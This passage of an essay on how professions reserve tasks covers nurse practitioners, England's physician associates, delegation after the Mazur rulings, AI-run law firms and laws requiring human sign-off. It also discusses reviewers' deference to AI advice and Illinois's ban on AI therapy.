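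The nurse practitioners also ordered more scans and consulted specialists more often. They prescribed fewer opioids, which do serious harm when prescribed wrongly, and more antibiotics, for which the greater danger is failing to prescribe them. Chan and Chen consider this pattern consistent with practitioners who have less diagnostic skill and adjust sensibly for it.

Nurse practitioners' care cost 7% more than doctors' for fairly simple cases, 12% more for the most complex quarter and 25% more for the most severe conditions. Chan and Chen estimate that sending a quarter of all emergency patients to nurse practitioners would cost the VHA a net $129 million a year, even after savings on wages. If those patients were the simplest quarter rather than average cases, the net cost would be about a fifth as large.

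Productivity differed even more between individuals than between the two professions. In random pairs of a nurse practitioner and a doctor, the nurse practitioner was more productive 38% of the time. Yet departments set pay and assigned cases largely by profession, with little regard for individual performance. A licence is a rough guide to competence, even in a profession with long training and strict selection.

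These findings conflict less than they appear to. Kleiner and colleagues measured the price of simple care, Alexander and Schnell studied places where doctors were scarce, and Chan and Chen studied emergency patients who could have seen a doctor the same day. A legislature that accepted all three results could let nurse practitioners work alone in underserved clinics and still want doctors to handle complex emergencies.

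More recent work fits this reading. In the December 2025 revision of their paper, Chan and Chen discuss a 2025 study by Currie and Zhang of primary care in the VHA. It found that nurse practitioners and physician assistants, taken together, may do no worse than doctors. Its data end in February 2017, so most of those practitioners were still supervised, and the result is better evidence about teams than about independent practice.

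Both professions have used the emergency study in their dispute. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, praised its causal method in *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED* after the *American Economic Review* published the study in 2026. When the working paper appeared in 2022, the president of the Emergency Nurses Association objected to its methodology and said it played down what advanced nurses contribute during a staffing crisis, according to *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED*. The staffing point is fair, because Chan and Chen compared nurse practitioners with doctors, and a department short of doctors may face a different choice.

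### Britain's physician associates

In England, a new profession took over some of doctors' work before anyone had agreed which tasks it should do. Physician associates, who train for far less time than doctors, joined the National Health Service (NHS) in 2002. Fewer than 20 worked in general practice in June 2015, when the health secretary promised 1,000. By June 2024 general practice had more than 2,000, counted as full-time posts. The number in hospitals rose from about 100 in 2015 to over 1,600 in March 2025.

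The government asked Gillian Leng, a professor and doctor, to review the associate role after public anger over several patients' deaths. In *The Leng review* (2025), she found that no national plan had explained how associates should fit into existing teams. Where there were too few doctors, managers sometimes used associates to fill gaps in the medical rota without allowing for their more limited training. Relatives of patients who died told her they had mistaken associates for doctors, and would have sought more help if they had known no doctor had been consulted.

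Leng found little good evidence on safety. Research in general practice did not show convincingly that associates were either safe or unsafe. Hospital studies were small and mostly covered emergency departments. Associates appeared more often than expected in coroners' warnings about preventable deaths, but less often in hospital records of "never events", serious errors that proper precautions should prevent. There was also no agreed list of tasks for associates, so associates and doctors could each work from their own. In Leng's survey of 8,558 staff, associates were significantly more likely than doctors to think that certain tasks were suitable for associates.

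Leng's 18 recommendations included renaming the role "physician assistant" and having a named doctor take responsibility for each assistant. She also recommended that new assistants work in hospitals for two years before moving to general practice. The recommendation closest to reserving a task was that assistants should not see *undifferentiated* patients, those with new symptoms whom no clinician has yet assessed, "except within clearly defined national clinical protocols". Her remit did not include writing detailed task lists for each setting, so the size of the exception still had to be decided.

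The government accepted every recommendation, but the boundary of the assistants' role remained unclear. Within weeks, NHS England issued guidance that appeared to soften its first instructions to general practices, according to *NHSE FAQ waters down physician associate review actions for GP practices* in Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners. A template job description on Pulse's website bars assistants from seeing undifferentiated patients, but also makes them "an initial point of assessment for minor or common conditions", which seems to involve seeing such patients.

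Both sides went to court and lost. A doctors' campaign group and the parents of Emily Chesterton challenged the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors and now associates, for setting no hard limits on associates' work. The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, supported the case. In September 2025 a judge ruled that the council had acted rationally, according to Healthcare Management's *High Court dismisses judicial review over regulation of PAs*. Hard limits might have stopped associates from doing work they were competent to do. In July 2026 the High Court refused the associates' own union permission to challenge the Leng reforms, finding all its arguments unarguable. The BMA's account of that ruling complained that many of the reforms were still not in place (BMA, 2026).

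Leng's draft protocol appeared in October 2026. It would let assistants see undifferentiated patients if they work in a team led by a consultant (a senior doctor) and a doctor makes the final diagnosis (Pye, 2026, *BMA criticises proposals for PAs to see some undifferentiated patients*). In general practice, they could see patients triaged as having "minor ailments". One supervisor could oversee up to three assistants. The protocol would be advisory and create no directly enforceable legal duties.

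Doctors objected that the exception would be broad enough to undo the rule. Matt Kneale, who co-chairs the Doctors' Association UK, argued that nobody can know at triage "which apparently minor presentation is hiding serious disease" (DAUK (2026)). The objection is strong because the protocol sorts patients by whether their illness is minor, which only an assessment can establish. A rule that allowed chatbots to advise on minor complaints would have the same defect.

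The doctors' case also concerns their own careers. In the association's survey of more than 680 doctors, 72.6% said they had lost training opportunities through working with associates. The BMA runs a campaign called *Preventing doctor substitution*. *BMA writes to health secretary over ANP 'concerns'* (Harland, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the BMA also asked the health secretary for urgent action on advanced practitioners. Many advanced practitioners are experienced nurses, so the dispute now extends well beyond the associates' short training.

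Medical colleges have meanwhile started to write their own lists of tasks for physician associates (PAs). In November 2026 the Royal College of Radiologists published a draft that would bar PAs from assessing new symptoms, prescribing, referring patients for imaging, and planning or delivering radiotherapy (Waters, 2026, *PAs' work in radiology defined in draft guidance by college*). After 24 years, PAs still had no settled national list. On 4 December the government was still consulting 84 organisations on the national protocol and refusing to name them (Pye, 2026, *PA consultation 'lacks transparency' as stakeholders remain unpublished, says BMA*).

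### Emergency rules during COVID-19

Governments can move boundaries much faster in an emergency. In spring 2020 many American governors suspended rules that required doctors to oversee nurse practitioners. The federal government waived its requirement that doctors supervise nurse anaesthetists in hospitals that treat Medicare patients. Most of these measures were temporary, and the federal waiver ended with the public health emergency in May 2023. A few outlasted the crisis. In 2020 Massachusetts let nurse practitioners with two years of supervised experience prescribe independently, and a law signed in January 2021 made the change permanent.

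England had no comparable rule to suspend for physician associates. Leng found that the strain of the pandemic encouraged the NHS to use them in new roles, and that staffing gaps during later strikes led it to extend those roles further. Because the American waivers expired, officials had to decide whether to keep the changes. The associates' new duties had no such deadline, and the dispute over them began only after they had become widespread.

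Evidence from the pandemic is little help in judging whether wider scopes of practice are safe. Hospitals were overcrowded and many patients stayed away, so a change in results after a rule changed could have had several causes. Chan and Chen ended their sample in January 2020, before the pandemic reached the United States. Leng noticed that post-pandemic research on associates was more often negative, but could not explain why.

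### What moves a boundary and what holds it

Staff shortages are the most consistent pressure to move professional boundaries. Nurse practitioners emerged in the 1960s, when Americans were finding it harder to get care and new federal programmes were paying to train more clinicians. In the same decade, a doctor retrained former navy medics as the first physician assistants, to work in places that lacked doctors. The pressure can also fade. In 2022 the Royal College of Anaesthetists predicted that, without action, Britain would be short of 11,000 anaesthetists by 2040. By 2025 the number of anaesthetists had grown so much that Leng thought the shortage unlikely, and she doubted the need to train more anaesthesia associates, who have a similar role to physician assistants but work in operating theatres.

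Cost pushes in the same direction, as the whitening kiosks and the price of a well-child visit show. Proof of competence has usually come after the boundary moved, if at all. The VHA let its nurse practitioners work without physician supervision almost six years before Chan and Chen published their first results. The NHS employed associates for more than two decades before a national review found the evidence of their competence inconclusive.

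Weak evidence tends to favour whatever arrangement already exists. Leng saw no convincing reason to abolish the associates or to leave them unchanged, so she kept the role but narrowed it. Incumbents can defend a boundary by sitting on boards, lobbying, and declining to supervise new practitioners. Any plan that depends on supervision needs doctors' cooperation, and supervising takes their time and can expose them to legal risk. A publicised death can turn opinion quickly, even when studies cannot establish whether patients die more often under the new practitioners than under the old ones.

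The arguments from shortage and cost are unusually strong for AI therapy, because a chatbot is available at any hour for little or no money. Therapists' objections deserve the same scrutiny as dentists', and so do the assurances of companies that sell the chatbots.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A nurse practitioner's training is largely complete at qualification, and later experience adds to it gradually, so Chan and Chen's data from 2017 to 2020 can still inform a decision in 2026. AI developers replace models within months. A study of one version, whether favourable or unfavourable, may not apply to the version in use when a legislature reads it. Anyone who licensed an AI system for a defined scope would have to decide which updates require a new examination.

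Chan and Chen's main sample included 156 nurse practitioners and 1,348 doctors, whose strengths and weaknesses varied widely. A poor practitioner harms a limited number of patients, and colleagues may notice. A widely used AI model can repeat one fault in millions of conversations on the same day, but its developer can also correct that fault everywhere at once, which no medical board can do with a profession.

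A regulator may hesitate to withdraw a model, its heaviest penalty, because every patient would lose it, including those it was helping, whereas a board can suspend one careless nurse and leave the others at work.

The nurse practitioners in the emergency departments also had help nearby. They consulted a specialist in 2.6 more visits per hundred than doctors did, and the VHA requires at least one physician on duty at all times. A person talking to a chatbot alone has no such help. If the law required a supervisor for every three chatbots, the ratio England's draft protocol would allow for assistants, much of the saving would disappear.

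AI is easier to judge than a human profession in one respect, because researchers can test it before any patient is involved. They can give a model the same written case a thousand times, vary one symptom, and compare its answers with those of doctors. Chan and Chen had to rely on chance differences in the staff roster, because no one was going to randomly assign 1.1 million emergency patients to a nurse or a doctor. Written cases leave out much of what happens in a real consultation, particularly in therapy, but a legislature could still ask for such tests before moving the boundary, which few have been able to do with a human profession.

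## Delegation and human sign-off

People outside the profession can perform a reserved task without any change in the law. In *delegation*, an authorised person has someone else perform the task but remains responsible for it. Ontario's Act lets professionals delegate controlled acts, and English solicitors were giving work to unqualified clerks in the nineteenth century. The reservation's effect then depends on how closely the authorised person must supervise. If a regular meeting is enough supervision, an apparent monopoly on the work may in practice determine only who is held responsible for mistakes.

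Newer laws apply a similar arrangement to AI. Under a rule of *human sign-off*, AI may prepare a decision but a person must make or approve it. English judges recently decided how little an authorised person may do. The case was about a human employee, but it now matters for software too.

### Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys

The case began when the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys claimed about £50,000 in unpaid fees from its clients Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart. It hired another firm, Goldsmith Bowers, to recover the money. Peter Middleton, the second firm's head of commercial litigation, signed the particulars of claim, the document that sets out a claimant's case, although he had no practising certificate (Skelton, 2026, *A sigh of relief*). Mazur and Stuart objected that he was conducting litigation, one of the six reserved legal activities, without authorisation.

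A county court judge rejected the objection because Middleton worked for an authorised firm. In September 2025 Mr Justice Sheldon disagreed in the High Court, holding that an unauthorised employee may support a solicitor who is conducting litigation but may not conduct it under a solicitor's supervision. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates them, had argued for this distinction. The ruling's consequences were severe, because carrying on a reserved activity without entitlement is a crime and a contempt of court. Supervised staff across the country had been running cases, and their only defence was that they had not known, and could not reasonably have known, that they were committing an offence.

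Some lawyers welcomed the ruling. John Gould, who chairs the firm Russell-Cooke, argued that it merely confirmed the 2007 Act and that supervision is no substitute for authorisation, according to New Law Journal's *Delegation or dereliction?* (2025). This argument has force, because Parliament's list of authorised people does little if anyone may do the work as long as a solicitor nominally supervises it. But the High Court's rule was also hard to apply, since the same letter could count as support or as conduct depending on who had really decided to send it. The rule could also produce perverse results, since a legal executive who had handled hundreds of cases might be unable to file a document that a newly qualified solicitor could.

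The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives (CILEX), whose members qualify by a different route from solicitors, had not been a party to the case but won permission to appeal. On 31 March 2026 three judges of the Court of Appeal reversed the High Court. *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026) summarises the court's reasoning, which distinguishes two parts of the statutory phrase "carry on the conduct of litigation". The "conduct of litigation" means the tasks, and the person who "carries on" that conduct is the one who directs and controls the tasks and is responsible for them. A paralegal who issues a claim on a solicitor's behalf therefore performs a task within the reserved activity but commits no offence, because the solicitor is the one carrying it on.

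History supported this reading. Solicitors had delegated widely before 2007, and the judges cited an 1883 House of Lords case that recognised the practice. They found that Parliament had not meant to change it much. Courts had taken a stricter line in two recent cases, *Ndole* and *Baxter*, but in both an unauthorised person was acting for someone who had no lawyer. The judges treated those cases as different in kind because people may conduct their own litigation but, unlike solicitors, have no right to delegate it to an unauthorised third party.

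The court held that the Act does not require a solicitor to approve each step before a subordinate takes it, rejecting the argument made by the Law Society and the SRA (Pump Court Chambers, 2026). Some work calls for prior approval, but for routine work it may be enough for the solicitor to meet regularly with the employee and check a sample of their work. The solicitor still owes the client and the court the same duties as if they had done everything themselves.

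The judges declined to list every act that counts as conducting litigation. Issuing a claim does, and so do formal steps such as serving documents. The Act's middle category, the "commencement, prosecution and defence" of proceedings, remains unclear. However, the parties more or less agreed that seven steps were unlikely to count:

1. work before a claim begins
2. legal advice about court proceedings
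3. letters to the other side
4. gathering evidence
5. instructing and liaising with experts and barristers
6. signing the statement of truth on a statement of case
7. signing other documents that court rules let a legal representative sign

Because nobody argued the contrary, a later court could reconsider the list. For now, anyone may do most of the work a client pays for in a lawsuit. Only a handful of formal steps remain reserved, and a solicitor may delegate those. The reservation still usefully guarantees that someone with a licence and insurance is responsible for the case, but it no longer does much to restrict who does the work.

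The court left the details of supervision to the regulators. The SRA replaced its nine pages of guidance with 24, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*. Under the SRA's *Effective supervision*, solicitors must be able to show that they directed the progress of each case, either through instructions for that case or through a standard process that refers unusual problems to them. Where work is low-risk and standardised, they may check a small sample of files, provided the sample includes files that the employee did not bring to them. The SRA also expects them to record why they chose their arrangements.

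Its fictional examples show roughly how much a solicitor may delegate. A solicitor handling minor road-accident claims may oversee three legal executives, who manage five paralegals, if the solicitor writes the standard letters, studies the caseload data and personally decides whether each medical report is adequate. A solicitor who has their own caseload and checks ten paralegals' work every few months is not supervising effectively. The SRA may take action if an unauthorised person decides strategy or deals with the court as though the case were theirs.

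### Whether software can take the paralegal's place

Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* reports that Philip Young, a solicitor who founded the AI-based law firm Garfield, wrote while the High Court's ruling still stood that software cannot conduct litigation at all. He reasoned that the Act forbids a *person* to carry on a reserved activity without entitlement, and software is not a person. Several firms that handle claims in bulk had approached him, hoping to use software in place of paralegals who might be breaking the law.

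Taken literally, this argument would make the reservation pointless. Parliament would have made it a crime for a trained paralegal to file a claim alone while allowing a program to do it unsupervised. A court could avoid that result by asking who runs the program, since the company behind it is a person in law. The SRA takes this approach towards the solicitors it regulates. Its warning notice *Misuse of AI* (August 2026) states that AI has no legal personality and that solicitors therefore remain accountable for its output.

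The appeal ruling supports a better argument for using software. If carrying on litigation means directing it and being responsible for it, it should not matter whether a paralegal, a program or a postal worker performs a delegated task. A solicitor who sets up the software, checks its work and answers for the result is doing what the Court of Appeal asked. On this view, AI is the latest of many aids lawyers have used, and refusing it would raise costs for clients who already struggle to pay.

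Those who doubt this reply that the court was considering people. Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur* reports that the Law Society warned before the appeal that the use of AI to make key decisions in a case "remains unresolved". The appeal did not resolve it. Akber Datoo, who co-chairs the Law Society's technology and law committee, observes that the Act does not define when a tool starts to determine the litigation. If a system chooses the next step, writes the pleading and triggers its filing, a solicitor who glances at the result may only be taking the blame. He compares this lawyer to a fuse, which does not direct the current and exists to fail when something goes wrong.

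Supervision of people also relies on things that software lacks. The SRA says supervision should always include direct discussion between supervisor and employee, and it expects employees to speak up when a task is beyond them. A paralegal who is unsure about a deadline will usually ask, partly from fear of the consequences, whereas a language model may give a wrong deadline as fluently as a right one. But a program can apply the same check to every file at any hour, and it can keep a complete record of its steps, which few paralegals do.

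The better reading is that a solicitor may delegate tasks to software, but only as far as the solicitor really controls the result. Hard cases will then depend on evidence about particular firms. This reading does not settle the position of someone who has no solicitor and asks a chatbot to run their case. Under *Ndole* and *Baxter*, that person cannot delegate the litigation to an unauthorised company, although the company may give purely mechanical help. Whether the company has gone further and assumed responsibility is a question of fact and degree. A service that drafts a claim for its customer to file seems safer than one that files the claim and deals with the court.

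### Garfield

The SRA authorised Garfield in spring 2025, after eight months of enquiries. The firm helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. A customer uploads an unpaid invoice and any contract. The system checks whether the claim is still within the time limit and whether the debtor appears solvent, then drafts a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. If the debtor replies, the system drafts an answer. It can go on to issue a claim, apply for judgment if the debtor fails to respond, and prepare the papers for a trial, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

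The SRA described several safeguards when it announced the decision. The system cannot propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing it. It takes each step only after the client approves. The firm must check the quality of the work, protect confidential information, guard against conflicts of interest and carry insurance. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces.

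These safeguards protect against different mistakes. A plumber who approves a letter can confirm the amount owed and the date of the job, but can't judge whether the claim is legally sound, so that check falls to the solicitor. In October 2025 the solicitor was Young, who checked every document before it went out. He planned to move to risk-based sampling once he was confident in the results. The Court of Appeal has since said that such sampling can be enough for routine work.

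The company holds the licence. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* names Young as head of legal practice and lists five of the six reserved activities, including probate work, which is unrelated to recovering small debts. A client can learn little from that list about what the software can do.

The firm's appeal is mainly its price. In a television test, Garfield and a trainee solicitor each prepared a claim for a builder owed £4,500. The trainee took four hours and cost £1,080 including tax, while Garfield took less than ten minutes and charged £120. A supervising lawyer who did not know who had prepared which claim preferred the trainee's papers because they contained more information, and thought a judge would need to ask questions about Garfield's. The builder said he would choose the AI. People owed this little often have to choose between an adequate claim and no claim at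 all. By mid-2026 clients had started more than 600 claims, and Garfield said it had recovered or resolved over £500,000 for them, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*.

In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second firm, LawFairy, which applies encoded immigration rules and refers questions of judgment to people. Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, reports that no other country had yet followed England in authorising such firms. Young told her that his lawyers now rarely change what Garfield produces, and that human review may soon add more risk than it removes. He may be right about small debts, but a low rate of corrections could mean either that the software is excellent or that the reviewers have stopped reading carefully.

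### Laws that reserve the decision

Solicitors chose to delegate, and courts then decided how much they could delegate. Some recent laws instead set the limit in advance, letting AI do the preparation and reserving the decision for a person.

California's SB 1120, which its sponsor called the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It governs utilization review, the process by which a health insurer decides whether to pay for care that a doctor has requested. Tobey, Birrane and Kopans (2024) explain in *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* that AI may assist with the review but may not decide whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's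 own history and circumstances. State senator Josh Becker, the sponsor, said in a statement published by the California Senate that AI "should not be the final say" on a patient's care.

A denial, unlike therapy, is a single event with a date and a recipient, so an investigator can easily establish that it happened. Under *California SB 1120*, a health plan that wilfully violates the law commits a crime. It is harder to establish what the physician did before the denial. The statute specifies what the physician must consider but sets no minimum time for considering it, and an insurer may show them the software's recommendation first.

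Italy's Law 132 of September 2025 sets different rules for courts and professions (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). Article 15 reserves to the judge every decision on what the law means, how it applies, what the facts and evidence show, and what order to make. Article 13 lets lawyers, accountants and other intellectual professionals use AI only for instrumental and supporting activities, and human intellectual work must prevail. These professionals must also tell clients in plain language which AI systems they use (text and commentary in Finanza e Fisco).

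The rule for judges reserves specific acts for them, so a judge who lets a program weigh the evidence has broken it, even if this would be hard to prove. The rule for professionals requires human work to prevail over AI's work, but nobody knows how to compare the two. If a lawyer spends an hour checking a contract that AI wrote in one minute, human work prevails when measured by time but not when measured by words. The duty to inform clients may do more good, because a client who knows about the AI can ask what the lawyer added.

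The European Union has dealt with this problem for longer. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, legislation and explicit consent, usually with a right to have a person review the case. Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, a company could try to evade it by employing somebody to press a button. In guidelines adopted in 2017, European data protection authorities wrote that a company cannot escape the rule by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement".

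The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had observed that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap, because it would not cover the agency and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

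Mazur and SCHUFA apply different tests to delegation. In Mazur, the Court of Appeal asked who directed the work and answered for it, and it accepted light supervision if that responsibility was real. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice asked what had determined the result, and it found that having a human at the end of the process did not change the answer. A law on AI decisions could use either test. Responsibility is easier to prove, because firms can write down who holds it. Influence is closer to what a person refused a loan or a scan cares about, but proving it requires data on how often reviewers depart from the machine's advice.

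### Human control of weapons

Governments have made similar promises about military force. A 2023 directive from the US Department of Defense required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, but neither signed a treaty or agreed to inspections.

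Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America (2026) in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*. China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. This wording is broader than Bessent's and contains no specific commitment. Bessent's description of the talks is therefore the only public evidence of an agreement on military decisions outside the nuclear field.

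Writing the promise down would help, but the written nuclear commitment has the weakness that SCHUFA exposed. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. A president might have a few minutes to respond, with a picture of the attack that comes from software that sorts radar and satellite data. The president would still formally make the final decision, but how free that decision is depends on whether advisers can question the software in time.

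### How closely reviewers look

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong (ProPublica, March 2023), is the best-known account of sign-off without real review, and it predates the current laws. Cigna, an American health insurer, used a system that checked each claim against the tests and procedures the company accepted for a given diagnosis and flagged mismatches. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to process 50. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said the system sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests after patients had already received them.

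The software was simple by today's standards. Licensed doctors' signatures formally satisfied a rule on medical review, but the system did the reviewing. Lawyers' supervision has gaps too, though less dramatic ones. The SRA once checked 76 files for evidence of supervision and found it in only 29, according to VinciWorks' *New SRA guidance on effective supervision*. Some supervisors may have done the work without recording it, but a regulator would have no way to tell.

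In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask. They struggle to judge how reliable a prediction is, they defer to wrong advice, and when they override an algorithm they often make the outcome worse. He thinks the policies also let officials defend a faulty system by pointing to the human who checks it, and shift blame for its failures onto that person instead of the agency that bought it.

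More recent experiments support Green on deference. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI, and let them consult a language model's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the doctors who received sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The sample was small and the cases were on paper, but the doctors were trained and knew that AI makes mistakes.

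Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied how people screen job applicants in *No Thoughts Just AI*. Their 528 participants chose between candidates of different races. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, they selected each group at about the same rate. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. Few of them probably thought they were approving discrimination. They saw reasonable-looking recommendations one candidate at a time, and the pattern appeared only when the researchers added up the choices.

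In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied a simpler task with more people. In three experiments, 1,372 participants answered puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. They could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Participants who used it also became more confident, even after errors. Paying participants for correct answers and telling them how they had done improved results overall but did not remove the harm from bad advice.

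A lawsuit or a denied operation has higher stakes than a laboratory puzzle, and a professional who could lose a licence may take more care. But working conditions often discourage that care. AlgorithmWatch's *All Rise For the Honorable AI* describes a Polish online arbitration court that shows arbitrators an algorithm's analysis before they rule and promises to settle disputes within 40 working hours. Anna Cybulko, an equality law specialist interviewed in the piece, says people tend to treat the data they receive as binding.

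Deferring to an AI may sometimes improve decisions. In the puzzle experiment, people gained more from good advice than they lost from bad advice, so if the AI is usually right, a reviewer who always agrees with it may do better than one who works alone. This is a reason to use the AI, and perhaps to drop the reviewer, but it does not justify a law that relies on the reviewer to catch the remaining errors.

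### Making the reviewer's work real

Defenders of sign-off can accept all of this and answer that the rules were too weak. Nobody at Cigna could have read a medical history in 1.2 seconds, and a regulator could have seen that from the computer logs alone. A minimum review time would rule out the worst cases, but it would take much more of doctors' time. Reviewing 300,000 denials takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and 25,000 hours at five minutes each, enough to occupy more than 70 doctors full time for two months. If the minimum applied only to denials, though, an insurer would have a financial reason to approve cheap claims rather than contest them, which many patients would welcome. A doctor could still meet the minimum by leaving a file open while doing something else.

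Auditing a sample of the work measures quality more directly, but how well it works depends on the kind of error. Suppose 1% of documents contain a serious mistake, scattered at random. A supervisor who checks 20 has an 82% chance (0.99 to the power of 20) of seeing none, and would have to check about 300 to bring that chance below 5%. But software often repeats the same mistake in every similar case, which a handful of files will reveal. In one of the SRA's fictional examples, a firm's template for advice on leases went out of date and stayed in use for over five years. A supervisor who compared a single letter with its lease might have caught the mistake. Sampling therefore suits a stable system that does repetitive work, such as debt letters, better than one that gives varied advice to vulnerable people.

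Auditors can also test the reviewers. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-ray screens to see whether staff notice them. An insurer or law firm could add known errors to the review queue and record how many the reviewers catch. This would show whether Young's low correction rate reflects accurate software or lawyers who miss mistakes. If his lawyers caught nearly all the planted errors and still changed almost nothing else, clients could trust the software more, and the case for moving to sampling would be strong.

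Requiring a reviewer to record reasons specific to the case is no longer a fair test of whether they have read the file, because a language model can write specific, plausible reasons in seconds. A regulator would have to require the reasons before the reviewer sees the AI's recommendation, or question the reviewer in person about a few decisions. The first option would also reduce deference to the AI, but it would lose much of the time that AI saves.

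Personal liability has the clearest record among lawyers. In the 2025 *Ayinde* case, a court referred a solicitor and a barrister to their regulators over false citations, and the judges made clear that lawyers remain responsible whatever tool they use. The threat has not stopped the practice. According to the Law Gazette, the SRA received 42 reports of wrongdoing involving AI between July 2025 and July 2026, some of which concern supervision. But liability rarely reaches anyone when errors stay hidden. Invented cases come to light because an opponent or a judge looks them up, whereas a patient denied coverage has no one comparable checking the decision for them, and ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal.

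It also matters who is liable. A doctor who faces thousands of claims a day cannot review them properly, however severe the penalty, and may have little power to slow the queue. Green proposes putting the burden on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show evidence that its form of human oversight works and submit that evidence for public approval. The SRA already applies part of this reasoning to law firms. In its example of the outdated template, the firm is fined £15,000, and in another the firm pays £30,000 because it gave twelve paralegals a part-time supervisor with no relevant experience. A health regulator could similarly treat an insurer's review quota as evidence against whoever set it.

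## American state laws that bar AI from therapy

In August 2025, Illinois enacted a short therapy statute that both reserves a task for humans and requires human sign-off. By November 2026, a hospital trade magazine counted seven states that ban AI therapy chatbots. These laws can target the therapy service, the claim to be a therapist, or a human therapist's use of AI. A general chatbot that coaches people through panic attacks may violate a ban on providing therapy but not a ban on claiming to be a therapist.

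### The Illinois Act, clause by clause

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". The word "improve" makes this definition far broader than Ontario's controlled act, which requires a serious disorder. Read literally, it covers a meditation class, and perhaps a running club that promises to relieve stress. Like New York's definition of medicine, it depends on exceptions to keep the law reasonable.

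The central clause forbids any person or company to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducts it. It mentions internet-based AI only as one way of providing therapy, so it also applies to unlicensed humans. Because the clause covers advertising, a company can break it before anyone uses its product.

Under further clauses, licensed professionals may use AI for *administrative support*, such as scheduling, billing and drafting messages about appointments, and for *supplementary support*, which includes keeping therapy notes, tracking progress in anonymised data and finding referrals. The professional stays fully responsible for what the software does. If a session is recorded or transcribed, the client must first receive written notice of what the AI is for and give explicit consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as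 consent.

The Act then lists four things that a professional may not let AI do:

1. make independent therapeutic decisions
2. interact directly with clients in therapeutic communication
3. produce recommendations or treatment plans without the professional's review and approval
4. detect emotions or mental states

Only the restriction on treatment plans is a sign-off rule. The restriction on talking to clients has no exception for review, so a psychologist who had a client practise exercises with a chatbot between sessions would break the Act even if they read every transcript. The ban on detecting mental states is hard to reconcile with the permission to track progress, because software that detects growing hopelessness in a client's notes over six weeks is arguably doing both.

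"Therapeutic communication" includes offering empathy to a person in distress, but only in "a clinical or professional setting". That limit narrows the rules for therapists, but it does not help a chatbot company, because the central clause on unlicensed therapy does not use the term "therapeutic communication".

The definition of a licensed professional oddly leaves out physicians, including psychiatrists. Legislators probably meant to exempt doctors from the limits on AI. But the central clause allows only licensed professionals to conduct therapy, so read literally, it bars psychiatrists from offering therapy at all. Courts are unlikely to accept that reading. In practice, the omission may leave psychiatrists free to use AI in ways that would put a psychologist in breach.

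Three activities are exempt. Religious counselling must come from religious leaders, and peer support from people who have lived with mental illness or addiction, so software qualifies for neither exemption. A chatbot company has a better chance with the third, which covers self-help materials and educational resources that are open to the public "and do not purport to offer therapy".

The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation investigates suspected violations. After a hearing, it can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act does not define what counts as one violation. If each conversation is a violation, a product with 500 Illinois users who each talk to it once a week risks penalties of up to $5 million a week. If offering the product is a single violation, the maximum is $10,000, a negligible amount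 for a large developer.

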